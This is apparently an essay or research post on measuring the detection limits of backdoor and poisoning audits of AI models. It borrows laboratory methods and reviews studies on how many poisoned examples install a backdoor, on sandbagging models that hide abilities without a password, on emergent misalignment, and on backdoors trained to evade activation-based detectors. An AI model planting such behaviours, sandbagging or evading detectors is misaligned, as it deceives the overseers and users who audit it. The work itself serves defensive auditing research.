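The blank has to be a fine-tuned model because a detector may react to harmless fine-tuning. In its guideline, CLSI similarly recommends that blanks for blood tests behave like real patient samples, and it cautions that removing a substance from a sample may alter other constituents that matter to the test.

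Independent replicates are easy to confuse with repeat readings. For the serum method, chemists injected each of five independent blanks into the instrument 12 times, which gave them 60 readings but only five independent replicates. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' 50 trials covered only ten backdoored models. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) makes the same distinction for audits that check whether a model saw test questions during training. It counts all repeated outputs on one question as a single outcome, because counting them separately would inflate the sample size.

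*Silicon Nanostructures for Biosensing* recommends stating the matrix with every limit of detection, because a limit established in a buffer solution may not hold in blood. For an AI detector, that means stating the base model and the training method.

### Where the analogy is weak

The strength of a planted signal, unlike a chemical concentration, has no unit that is independent of the instrument. Converting a detection limit of 8.2 points of expressed strength into a number of poisoned training examples requires a separate experiment. Expressed strength also depends on the prompts used to measure it.

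CLSI says that some screening tests for blood clotting have no detection limit as such, because they measure the combined effect of many proteins and enzymes rather than a single quantity. Where a laboratory has only an instrument signal and no concentration, CLSI regards detection limits as useful only for the manufacturer's internal quality control. Similarly, a tool's developers could use a detection limit stated purely as a score to check that the tool still works as it did last month, but not to learn which hidden behaviours it would miss.

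*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* uses a more natural unit, the share of test questions that the model saw in training. Its analysis also requires that a question the model has seen produce the same distribution of outputs whether the model saw 1% of the questions or 50%. The average score then rises linearly with the share.

Planted behaviours give less reason to expect a straight line. Installation in *SilentCall* was closer to a step, and Yan and colleagues found that more intensive training could make a backdoor harder to detect. Even in chemistry, as Armbruster and Pry note, the limit of detection may lie below the straight part of the calibration curve. In the invented example, a slope of 0.02 is safe to use only if researchers measured it near 8 points. If they measured it between 20 and 60 points and the score barely moves below 10, the true limit is higher than 8.2.

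Errors may also not follow a bell curve. For blanks, CLSI expects most laboratories to rank the results instead of assuming one. With *B* results in ascending order, the limit of blank is the result at position 0.5 + 0.95*B*. For 60 blanks this is position 57.5, halfway between the 57th and 58th results. *Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain* used this method for a protein found in blood, and the limit was zero because so many blanks read exactly zero. A detector that counts suspicious strings could produce the same pattern. Ranking needs enough blanks, because with ten the formula picks the highest result, and with fewer the position is past the end of the list.

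Scores from weak plants can depart further from the bell curve, because the signal may take hold in some training runs and not in others. To extend the invented example, suppose that at a certain poison count 90% of runs install the habit and average 0.60, while the other 10% score like blanks. All the runs together average 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The formula then gives a limit of detection of 0.43, so models at this poison count seem comfortably detectable. But the auditor misses 9.5% of them, which is nearly all of the runs where the habit failed to install. Armbruster and Pry's direct check would expose the error, since more than 5% of the scores fall below the limit of blank.

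The spread can change with the strength as well. For this case CLSI recommends a precision profile, a curve of standard deviation against concentration. If the standard deviation is *a* + *bx* at a reading *x*, the limit of detection is the reading that satisfies

*x* = limit of blank + 1.645(*a* + *bx*).

If the standard deviation rises linearly from 0.04 at the blanks' average of 0.10 to 0.06 at the weak models' average of 0.20, then *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2. The limit rises from 0.265 to 0.296, or from 8.2 to 9.8 points.

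Chemistry offers less help when someone is trying to evade detection, because a pollutant does not adapt to the instrument, while someone who hides a behaviour in a model may know which detectors auditors use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a backdoor so that activation-based detectors could no longer separate triggered inputs from clean ones. The paper's own detector, which does not depend on activation patterns, still separated them perfectly. Two backdoors with the same expressed strength can therefore fall on opposite sides of one tool's detection limit, and a limit measured on ordinary planted signals does not cover signals trained to evade that tool.

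The definition of the limit does not depend on linearity or normal errors. An experimenter can use blanks to set a false-positive rate, choose a detection probability, train several models at each strength, and report the weakest strength at which the tool reaches that probability. But using the multiplier of 1.645 requires evidence that the scores are roughly normal, and using 3σ ÷ *S* requires evidence that the response is linear near the limit. Without that evidence, the ranked blanks and the 95% definition for yes-or-no tests are safer.

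### The closest published work

No published study of AI auditing appears to report a limit of blank or a limit of detection for its detector, so applying these concepts to models is an analogy, not an established practice. But several papers from 2026 use parts of the same reasoning.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of AI models trained on gene activity, has a formula with the same two error rates as Currie's. The number of measurements needed to detect an effect of size *μ* is

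*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) · *τσ* ÷ *μ*)².

Here *z*₁ is the multiplier for false positives, *z*₂ is the multiplier for misses, and *τ* allows for extreme values. For one measurement with *τ* = 1 and both multipliers set to 1.645, the smallest detectable effect is Currie's 3.29σ. The paper raises *z*₁ as the number of comparisons grows, which matters for tools that search through many features of a model. For one measurement and a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power, the smallest detectable effect is 3.6σ with a single comparison and 5.1σ with a hundred.

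Other researchers check whether their instrument could have found anything. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether language models can report on changes made to their own computation. A failure to report would mean little if the change left no trace, so the researchers first train a simple classifier to detect the change from the model's activations. On one model it is 95.8% accurate, against 50% for guessing. None of 200 refits with shuffled labels, which serve much the same purpose as blanks, does as well. The researchers also test the whole scoring procedure on a further model trained to report the change.

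*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests an instrument that measures how far a direction in a model's activations lies within a set of directions associated with moral content. The test uses random directions, matched to the statistics of the model's activations, as blanks. At the point where one model decides whether to refuse a request, 95% of these blanks scored below 0.557, which corresponds to a limit of blank. Directions known to carry moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47 there, so the instrument could not distinguish them from blanks. A low score for any other direction at that point was therefore not evidence that the direction lacked moral content.

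*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) comes closest to a measured limit of detection. It reports that certain descriptions of a neural network's training state predicted the network's response no better than placebos did, once conventional measurements were taken into account. To find out what the test could have detected, the study added a known signal to the descriptions at graded strengths. The signal did not stand out at half a standard deviation, where the exceedance (roughly, how often a placebo did as well) was 0.197. The exceedance fell to 0.016 at one standard deviation and stayed there at higher strengths. The added signal became detectable at about 7.7 times the strength of the signal in the real descriptions. The paper gives no detection probability, such as 95%, and makes no claim about signals that are weaker or of another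 kind.

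## Varying the amount of poisoned training data

In a poison series, the experimenter trains several models on different amounts of poisoned data and tries to keep everything else the same. This is hard because changing the number of poisoned examples also changes their share of the data and alters either the amount of clean data or the length of training.

### Building the series

The experimenter can add poisoned examples to a fixed clean set, as Sun and colleagues did, or replace clean examples with poisoned ones so that the total stays the same. The table shows both designs for a clean set of 1,000 examples.

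| Design | Poisoned | Clean | Total | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 4.8% |
| Replace 50 | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Replace 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Add 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

The two designs barely differ at low poisoning rates, but at 50% one model trains on twice as many poisoned examples as the other. Two laboratories that both report "50% poison" may therefore have built quite different models.

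Adding examples also lengthens training. If the number of epochs (passes through the data) is fixed, training on 2,000 examples takes twice as many steps as training on 1,000. The experimenter can fix the number of steps instead, but then the model trains on each example fewer times. Replacing clean examples with poisoned ones keeps both steps and epochs constant but leaves less clean data. This matters for a behaviour with a trigger, because the clean examples teach the model when not to show the behaviour.

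Results also vary with the choice of examples. *SilentCall* drew its training sets from the same shuffled pools, so each larger set contained all of the smaller ones. This means a difference between two doses can't come from a luckier selection of examples.

### When count and rate come apart

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained from scratch language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. Larger models usually train on more text, and here the standard amount was about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

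Suppose both training sets contain 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average length. The poison comes to 420,000 tokens in each set, which is 0.0035% of the small model's data but only 0.00016% of the large model's. Keeping the rate at 0.0035% in the larger set would require about 5,400 poisoned documents. If the poisoning rate determined the outcome, 250 documents should have had a much weaker effect on the large model.

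Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models switch to gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful backdoor. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, no backdoor succeeded.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could also explain those results if it happened to cancel out the dilution by extra clean text. To test this, Souly and colleagues also trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the standard amount of text. The same number of poisoned documents still had a similar effect with model size held fixed. In total they trained 72 models, with three training seeds for each of 24 combinations.

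The team also varied the poisoning rate within a fixed amount of training. Starting from the halfway point of the original training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. At rates from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on equal numbers of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. In those runs, every poisoned example came with a clean one of the same kind without the trigger, so the contrast between the two stayed constant as the number of poisoned examples rose.

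The effect of poisoned examples also depends on how they are packed into batches and when they appear in training. A model processes its examples in batches and adjusts its weights after each batch. The Pythia model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, and dense packing provides fewer of these for the same number of examples. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a pace that differed between three mixtures even though all three had started with almost perfect success rates. A poison series should therefore fix when the poisoned examples appear, as well as how many there are.

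### The evidence from 161 fine-tuning runs

*SilentCall* tests more closely spaced amounts of poisoned data on a different kind of behaviour, an unauthorized action by an AI agent. Each of its 161 runs combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. The paper also groups the runs by poisoning rate.

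| Poisoning rate | Runs | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 (0%) |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 (100%) |

*SilentCall* cites the dip at 35–45% as evidence that the poisoning rate does not determine installation, since grouping by count gives a steady rise. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gap between 6 of 17 and 22 of 48 could easily be chance. Apart from that dip, installation becomes more common as the rate rises. That rise would appear even if only the count mattered, because the runs with the most poison also tend to have the highest rates. The floor at 750 is better evidence because it held at every amount of clean data.

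Training length complicates the comparison. Every run lasted two epochs, so a set of 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples gave the model less than half as much training as a set of 750 and 3,181. Small clean sets combined high poisoning rates with short training, which may have hidden some effect of the rate. All the runs also used one model of 4 billion parameters and one planted behaviour. Neither the minimum of 750 examples in these runs nor the minimum of somewhere between 100 and 250 documents in pretraining is a general threshold, because each comes from a particular set-up. In both studies, extra clean data did little to prevent a fixed amount of poison from working.

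### A switch where a scale was wanted

In *SilentCall*, more poison mainly raised the odds of installing the behaviour, rather than making it somewhat stronger, as an experimenter would want for a graded test. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their training seed, yet their attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The 78% average describes none of them well. The training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, didn't reveal these differences, since all four runs finished within 0.007 of each other.

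Intermediate strengths do occur, but they result from the random seed rather than the dose. Four seeds are too few to estimate the probability of installation at a given dose. If two of four runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 93%, so *SilentCall* does not report installation probabilities for individual combinations.

A detection curve plotted against the poison count can then be misleading. Let *π* be the share of runs that install the behaviour at a given count, *d* the share of installed models that the detector flags, and *f* the share of failed runs that it flags. The overall probability of detection is

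*P* = *πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*.

A detector might flag 98% of models with the behaviour installed and 2% of both blanks and failed runs. As *π*, the fraction of runs that install the behaviour, rises from 0 to 1, *P*, the probability that a model is flagged, rises smoothly from 2% to 98%. The slope comes entirely from the training, though it looks like a textbook detection curve. This detector reaches 95% at the number of poisoned examples where 97% of runs install the behaviour. A far more sensitive tool that flags every installed model, with the same false-positive rate, reaches 95% where 95% of runs do. The two would have nearly the same limit of detection in poisoned examples, even if one could find much fainter behaviours than the other. To avoid this, the experimenter has to measure the expressed strength of every model and report detection against that as well.

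The ratio of poisoned to clean data has its own effect, which can easily be mistaken for strength in a simple poison series. *SilentCall* found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour often appeared on ordinary prompts without the trigger. The table covers the 63 runs that installed the backdoor.

| Clean examples | Installed models | Models that leak on at most 2% of ordinary prompts | Median leak |
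|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Of the 36 models with at least as many clean as poisoned examples, 31 leaked on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 7 of the other 27. The poisoning rate therefore matters here, because it helps determine trigger salience. If a model leaks 94% of the time, an auditor who can recognize the planted action will probably see it on the first prompt. At 0.3%, the same auditor needs about 1,000 independent prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An experimenter who raises the poison count while holding the clean data fixed may therefore see a black-box tool's detection rate rise sharply at high doses only because the behaviour now appears on ordinary prompts.

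### Activation drift and behaviour at low doses

An exploratory 2026 experiment on emergent misalignment compared white-box and black-box signals across one series of poisoned datasets. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from a narrow field starts to give hostile or dangerous answers in other fields too. The experimenter mixed bad medical advice with good advice, so that the bad advice made up 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of the fine-tuning data. The models were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original model.

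For the white-box measurement, the experimenter gave the same prompts to each poisoned model and to a model trained only on good advice, then measured the cosine distance between their activations at the twelfth layer. This distance is zero when two sets of activations point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. At a dose of 5%, it was already 28% of its value at full dose, and at 10% it was 45%.

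Behaviour changed only at much higher doses. Language models judged answers to a wide range of open-ended questions and flagged a meaningful share only at a dose of 100%. The experimenter then had Claude search over many rounds for prompts whose answers scored at least 10 points below the benign model's, on an alignment score from two judges, at the lowest possible dose. For the best set of 20 prompts, that dose fell on average from about 91% to 76%. The most effective questions offered a fixed choice of answers, raised the stakes or hinted that safety standards could be relaxed. With the improved prompts, detection began at a dose of 50%. An existing set of questions about deception did better still on the larger model, so even this threshold depends on what the auditor asks.

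The experiment does not yet show that the white-box method has a detection limit ten times lower than the black-box one, at 5% against 50%. The judges' scores had to pass a threshold to count as detection, whereas any amount of drift counted. Drift is also measured from the benign reference model, so its curve starts at zero by construction. A second benign model, trained on the same good advice with a different seed, would almost certainly be some distance from the first. If that distance were typically 2% of the full-dose drift, the reading at 5% poison would stand out clearly, but if it were 30%, the reading would be indistinguishable from that of a benign model.

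The experimenter reported no such comparison between benign models. Without it, the 28% is a measurement of drift but not a detection.

*SilentCall* gives a reason to take this problem seriously. It measured how far benign and poisoned fine-tuning each moved a model's activations from those of the original, using a divergence between the distributions. Poisoned fine-tuning moved them only 1.04 times as far as benign fine-tuning at 4 billion parameters, and 1.20 times as far at 8 billion. Weights separated the two better, with ratios of 2.20 and 1.46 on a different measure. The medical experiment should suffer less from this problem because its reference model had also been fine-tuned on medical advice and shared any drift from that training, though random differences between training runs would remain.

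The experimenter calls the conclusions exploratory, since they were reached on a minimal computing budget and need replication with other models and other kinds of bad data. The doses are also measured as shares of the data, so if the number of bad examples matters here as it did for backdoors, a 5% dose of a much larger dataset could have a stronger effect. The gap between drift and behaviour is still worth following up, because it suggests a range of doses where a white-box tool might find a change that questioning the model would not reveal.

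### Detection that falls as the dose rises

More poison does not always make detection easier, just as heavier training did not for Yan and colleagues. Some tools that search a training set for poisoned examples look for rare items, so they fail when poisoned examples are common.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied this in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP represents each image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. Poisoned images share a trigger, so they end up near one another and far from the clean ones. The team tested several measures of how isolated a point is:

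- The *k*-distance is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour.
- The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) divides a point's *k*-distance by that of each of its *k* nearest neighbours and averages the results. A value well above 1 means that the point is more isolated than the points around it.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows as the search widens.

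Each method scored the images in random batches of 2,048, normally with *k* = 16. The table gives the AUC for separating poisoned from clean images when the trigger was a small patch. The second column gives the average number of poisoned images per batch, calculated from the batch size.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch | *k*-distance | SLOF | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
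| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.012 |
| 10%, with *k* = 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At 0.01%, a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch, so its sixteenth neighbour is a distant clean image and its *k*-distance is large. At 10%, the batch contains about 205 poisoned images, and the sixteenth neighbour is likely to be another of them. SLOF degrades more than the plain distance because it is a ratio. When a point's neighbours are poisoned too, they have similar *k*-distances, and the ratio moves towards 1, as it does for clean images. Raising *k* to 256 restores both methods, because about 205 poisoned images cannot fill 256 neighbour positions, so the 256th neighbour must be clean. With *k* at 16, both methods stay almost perfect up to 5%, even though an average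 batch already holds more than 16 poisoned images at 1%, presumably because the poisoned group is still sparser than the clean ones.

LID fails differently, because its ranking reverses. An AUC near zero means that almost every poisoned image scores lower than almost every clean one. This probably follows from how LID is defined. A lone poisoned image has no close neighbours but many clean ones farther away at similar distances, which gives a high score. Within a group of poisoned images, the first neighbours are very close and the count grows gradually with distance, which gives a low score. Someone who knew the poisoning rate could reverse the ranking and get excellent results, but an auditor doesn't normally know the rate. Somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, the AUC must also pass through 0.5, where the score is useless in either direction.

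Medical laboratories call a similar problem the high-dose hook effect. In a sandwich immunoassay, two antibodies have to attach to the same target molecule to produce a signal. If the sample contains too much of the target, the two antibodies mostly attach to different molecules and the reading drops, so a very high concentration can look like a low one. The usual remedy is to dilute the sample and test it again. An auditor of training data could repeat the search with several values of *k*. Huang and colleagues consider poisoning rates above 5% very unlikely in datasets collected from the web, but such rates are common in fine-tuning experiments, including many of the runs described above. A report of such a tool's lower limit of detection is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the dose at which performance starts to fall again.

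### A detector whose curve levels off

*HalluProbe*, a detector for models that describe images in words, has no neighbourhood that poison could fill. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, planted backdoors that made such models write "dog" where they should have written "person" whenever a trigger was present. Training of this kind also makes the model slightly too ready to write "dog" in general, although a clear image normally suppresses the tendency. The detector brings it out in three steps:

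1. It adds heavy noise to 100 clean images and adjusts the model's word choices to favour words whose scores rise when the image becomes unclear.
2. It produces a second description of each image with the opposite adjustment and keeps only the words that appear in the first description alone.
3. It subtracts the share of the second most frequent of these words from that of the most frequent. In a clean model the invented words vary, so the gap is small. A gap above 0.023 counts as a backdoor.

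At the standard poisoning rate of 5%, the method flagged 19 to 24 of the 24 poisoned models in each of 18 combinations of model and attack. It also flagged two of 24 clean models in two of the three model families and one of 24 in the third. When Guo and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, detection rose rapidly at low rates and then stayed near its maximum. Detection also rose with more epochs of training on the poisoned data, mostly in the first two. The paper reports these results as accuracy, but they are true-positive rates because they cover only poisoned models. The false-positive rate did not change with the poisoning rate or the number of epochs because the threshold stayed fixed.

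It makes sense that detection does not decline, because further poisoning strengthens the preference for the target word that the detector measures. The rise is harder to interpret because the attack success rate levelled off over the same range of poisoning rates, so much of the curve may reflect the point at which the backdoor became established, as in the calculation with *π*. For the simplest attack, however, detection approached its ceiling before the attack success rate peaked, which suggests that the method can flag some backdoors that are not yet fully established. Plotting detection against each model's attack success rate would test this directly.

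## Clean models, replicates and the fitted detection curve

Medical laboratories usually estimate a detection limit in two rounds. *Analytical Performance and Clinical Evaluation of a Fully Automated Multiplex RT-qPCR Platform* describes this for a test for brain infections. The researchers added known amounts of reference material to uninfected spinal fluid. They first tested widely spaced concentrations, four times each, to find the lowest one that was always positive. They then ran 24 tests each at that concentration and four others around it, fitted a curve to the results, and took the concentration at which the curve reaches 95% positive as the detection limit.

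With models in place of samples, the procedure has five steps:

1. Train blanks.
2. Run the detector on the blanks and set its threshold from their scores.
3. Plant the signal at a few widely spaced strengths to find roughly where the detection rate rises.
4. Choose closely spaced strengths across that rise and train several models at each, every one with its own training seed.
5. Fit a detection curve and read off the strengths at which it reaches 50% and 95%, with a confidence interval for each.

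### Why the base model is a poor blank

The untouched base model is a poor blank, even though it needs no further training, because it lacks the effects of harmless fine-tuning. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies a detector for LoRA adapters, which are small files of extra weights. The detector measures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies across the parts of the model. In units of one ten-thousandth, clean adapters scored from 1.024 to 1.052 and poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. A base model without an adapter has no changes, so it would score zero. An experimenter who used it as the blank might set the threshold at 0.5 and report a flawless detector, but that threshold would also flag all the clean adapters in the study.

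In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) designed their clean models so that a blue team could not win merely by noticing that a model had been fine-tuned. A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities during a test. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed badly on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign, but two of them were fine-tuned to have harmless odd habits. Baobab over-used double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched language in the middle of its reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct padded with layers that do nothing, which made it look larger. The blue team had the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a trusted reference.

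After the first round, the blue team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models. It gave Yew 95%, even though Yew was the reference model with padding, because it had expected the models under test to be more capable than the reference and grew suspicious when Yew wasn't. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably overstate what the team believed. Still, the team had raised no false alarms in an earlier trial game with three benign models that had no added habits. The measured false-positive rate rose from zero of three to three of three, in part because the benign models in the later game were harder to distinguish from sandbagging ones.

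In the second round, the blue team could also train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned a model on one correct worked answer, repeated the training many times, and kept the version whose score rose most. This should bring out an ability that a model is hiding. It worked on the sandbagger Cedar, and later analysis showed that it would have worked on the other sandbagger too. But Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions also rose by 10 percentage points, and the trusted reference gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. The blue team still believed that Baobab was sandbagging.

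Under the rules, a model counted as a sandbagger if the password raised its score by at least 10 points on some test. Clean models could therefore gain as much from training as the smallest hidden ability that counted. Keeping the best of many versions also inflates the measured gain by chance, so clean models have to go through the same selection as suspect models. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to near 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the moves it had been shown. An auditor with no clean models for comparison might have mistaken that rise for a hidden ability.

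Comparing each suspect with a single reference model misled the blue team, because different benign models improved with different prompts. A separate detector for signs of deception in the activations gave Maple a higher score than a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference vanished when Taylor and colleagues used a larger and more varied set. They decline to estimate a detection rate because the games involved only ten models and one blue team.

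For a poison series, the blank should share the base model, the clean data and the number of training steps with the planted models. A stricter blank would also be trained on the same number of extra examples, with a harmless phrase in place of the trigger and correct answers. This would identify a detector that reacts to any small batch of unusual data. Lelle's blanks omit the extra examples.

### Setting the threshold

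With few blanks, experimenters often set the threshold at the highest blank score, which guarantees no false alarms on those blanks. A new blank will exceed the highest of *n* earlier ones with an average probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The false-alarm rate could be much higher, because the earlier blanks might all happen to have low scores. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the same as for zero false alarms in *n* fresh trials.

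| Blanks | Average false-positive rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, instead set the floor with a mathematical guarantee. Their test compares a model with an earlier, approved version. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 on a trait such as toxicity. The auditor chooses a tolerance, ε, and the test checks whether the distance between the two sets of scores is greater than ε.

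The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the distance is at most ε. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. A small neural network, φ, trained only on earlier answers, assigns each score a value between −*q* and *q*, where *q* is less than ½. After each pair of answers, the auditor multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) ÷ e^ε,

where *b* is the score of the old version's answer and *b*′ that of the new version's. Richter and colleagues define the distance as the largest average value of φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) that any such network could achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The wealth therefore does not grow on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

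An auditor who declares a change when the wealth reaches 20 thus has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. This holds no matter how many prompts the auditor uses or when they stop. If the distance is greater than ε and the network learns well enough, the wealth will eventually reach 20.

Richter and colleagues set ε to zero and compared models with themselves, changing only the random seed for generating text. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also trained toxic versions of three models, and the test detected even the versions closest to the originals almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts.

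The tolerance, ε, matters because harmless fine-tuning also changes behaviour. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, including translation and mathematics. They set ε to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the text-generation settings, and the test flagged all five models every time. These alarms were correct because toxicity had risen, but an auditor looking for planted behaviours would treat the five models as blanks and count the alarms as false. A larger ε would stop them, since each model's detection rate fell as ε approached that model's own distance.

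An auditor could choose ε by measuring how far apart harmlessly fine-tuned models lie. This again requires a good set of blanks, and the distances are estimates. In two settings, the test raised 3 alarms in 24 runs on a model whose estimated distance was within the tolerance. The alarms may be due to chance, since a true false-positive rate of 5% would produce three or more about 12% of the time, or to a poor estimate of the distance.

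The guarantee applies to the floor of the detection curve and gives little assurance about how soon the curve rises. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

### Thirty outputs from one model

Thirty outputs from one model are repeat measurements, not independent replicates, because they share the same starting weights, order of training examples and selection of poisoned examples. If the backdoor installed unusually well in that run, it will be easier to detect in all thirty.

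Lelle's adapters show how large the error can be. At 22 poisoned examples, three adapters trained with different seeds had an average attack success rate of 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Lelle tested each adapter on 60 prompts, and sampling noise from that many prompts would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. Most of the spread, about 21 points, therefore came from differences between the training runs.

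Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate the average attack success rate at this poison count. With 30 outputs from one adapter, the standard error is about 22 points, and thousands more outputs from the same adapter would reduce it only to 21. One output from each of 30 adapters would give a standard error of about 8 points. The 30 outputs from one adapter give roughly the same precision as one output from each of four adapters.

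The result also depends on what varies between replicates. Lelle used one seed to control the selection of poisoned examples, the starting weights and the order of the data. Varying all three together suits an estimate of the detection limit, because a model from an unknown source could differ in all of them. Lelle attributes the spread in attack success to the selection of examples, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary that selection alone, so it does not show which of the three causes the variation.

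### The fitted curve

The usual curve is logistic. With the floor *f* and ceiling *c* from the earlier formula for the detection curve, it is

*P*(*x*) = *f* + (*c* − *f*) ÷ (1 + e^(−β(*x* − α))).

*x* is the strength of the signal or its logarithm, α is the midpoint of the rise, and β sets its steepness. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* uses this curve for people's reports of whether they saw a faint light. The curve's floor is the rate at which people report a light that was not there, and its ceiling allows for people occasionally missing bright lights. A probit curve has the same floor and ceiling but takes its S shape from the normal distribution. The two curves differ little except far into the tails.

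A computer program usually fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of α and β that make the observed hits and misses most probable. The strength at which the curve reaches a detection probability *p* is then

*x*ₚ = α + (1 ÷ β) · ln((*p* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *p*)).

The 95% limit depends heavily on the ceiling. With a floor of 5%, the limit lies 3.1 ÷ β above the midpoint if the ceiling is 99%, and 4.5 ÷ β above it if the ceiling is 96%. If the ceiling is 95% or lower, there is no 95% limit. The 50% point hardly changes with the ceiling, so it is safer for comparing two versions of a tool.

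Taking the floor from the blanks is better than having the program estimate it from weak signals. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* does the equivalent for animals that lick when they notice brain stimulation, fixing the floor at the rate of licking on trials without stimulation. For the ceiling, the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting such curves, warns against estimating it from an experiment with few trials near the top of the curve, because the data then contain almost no information about it. A poison series should therefore include a few strengths well above the rising part of the curve.

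To get confidence intervals, the experimenter can repeatedly resample the tested models at random, refit the curve each time, and see how much the 50% and 95% points vary. The experimenter has to resample whole models, because resampling individual outputs would treat 30 outputs from one model as 30 replicates.

### A sweep from 15 to 24 poisoned examples

Lelle's study, a single-author preprint from May 2026, comes close to carrying out the first four steps. The defender in the study downloads an adapter from a public website and wants to check it before use. The defender has the adapter's weights and knows its advertised task, but doesn't have the training data or know the trigger. The task is to label prompts as harmless or as injections, which are attempts to override an AI system's instructions. The poisoned adapters label an injection as harmless when it follows a citation of a particular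 internet standard (an RFC).

The base model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the clean training set had 546 examples. In a first round with one seed, the attack success rate was below 2% with up to 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. Lelle then trained three adapters for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. Every run used 200 training steps, so adding poisoned examples did not lengthen the training.

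The defender's behavioural test puts a series of phrases, or probes, in front of injection prompts and records how often each probe makes the adapter answer "harmless". The mean attack rate is the average of these rates over all probes, and the outlier gap is the highest rate minus that average. A narrow backdoor, which responds to very few phrases, produces a large gap and a low mean, while a broad one raises both.

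Lelle set the thresholds at the highest scores of four clean adapters and tested three sets of probes on the 30 poisoned ones.

| Probe set | Probes | AUC, outlier gap | Caught by outlier gap | AUC, mean attack rate | Caught by mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, other RFC citations and unrelated phrases | 21 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
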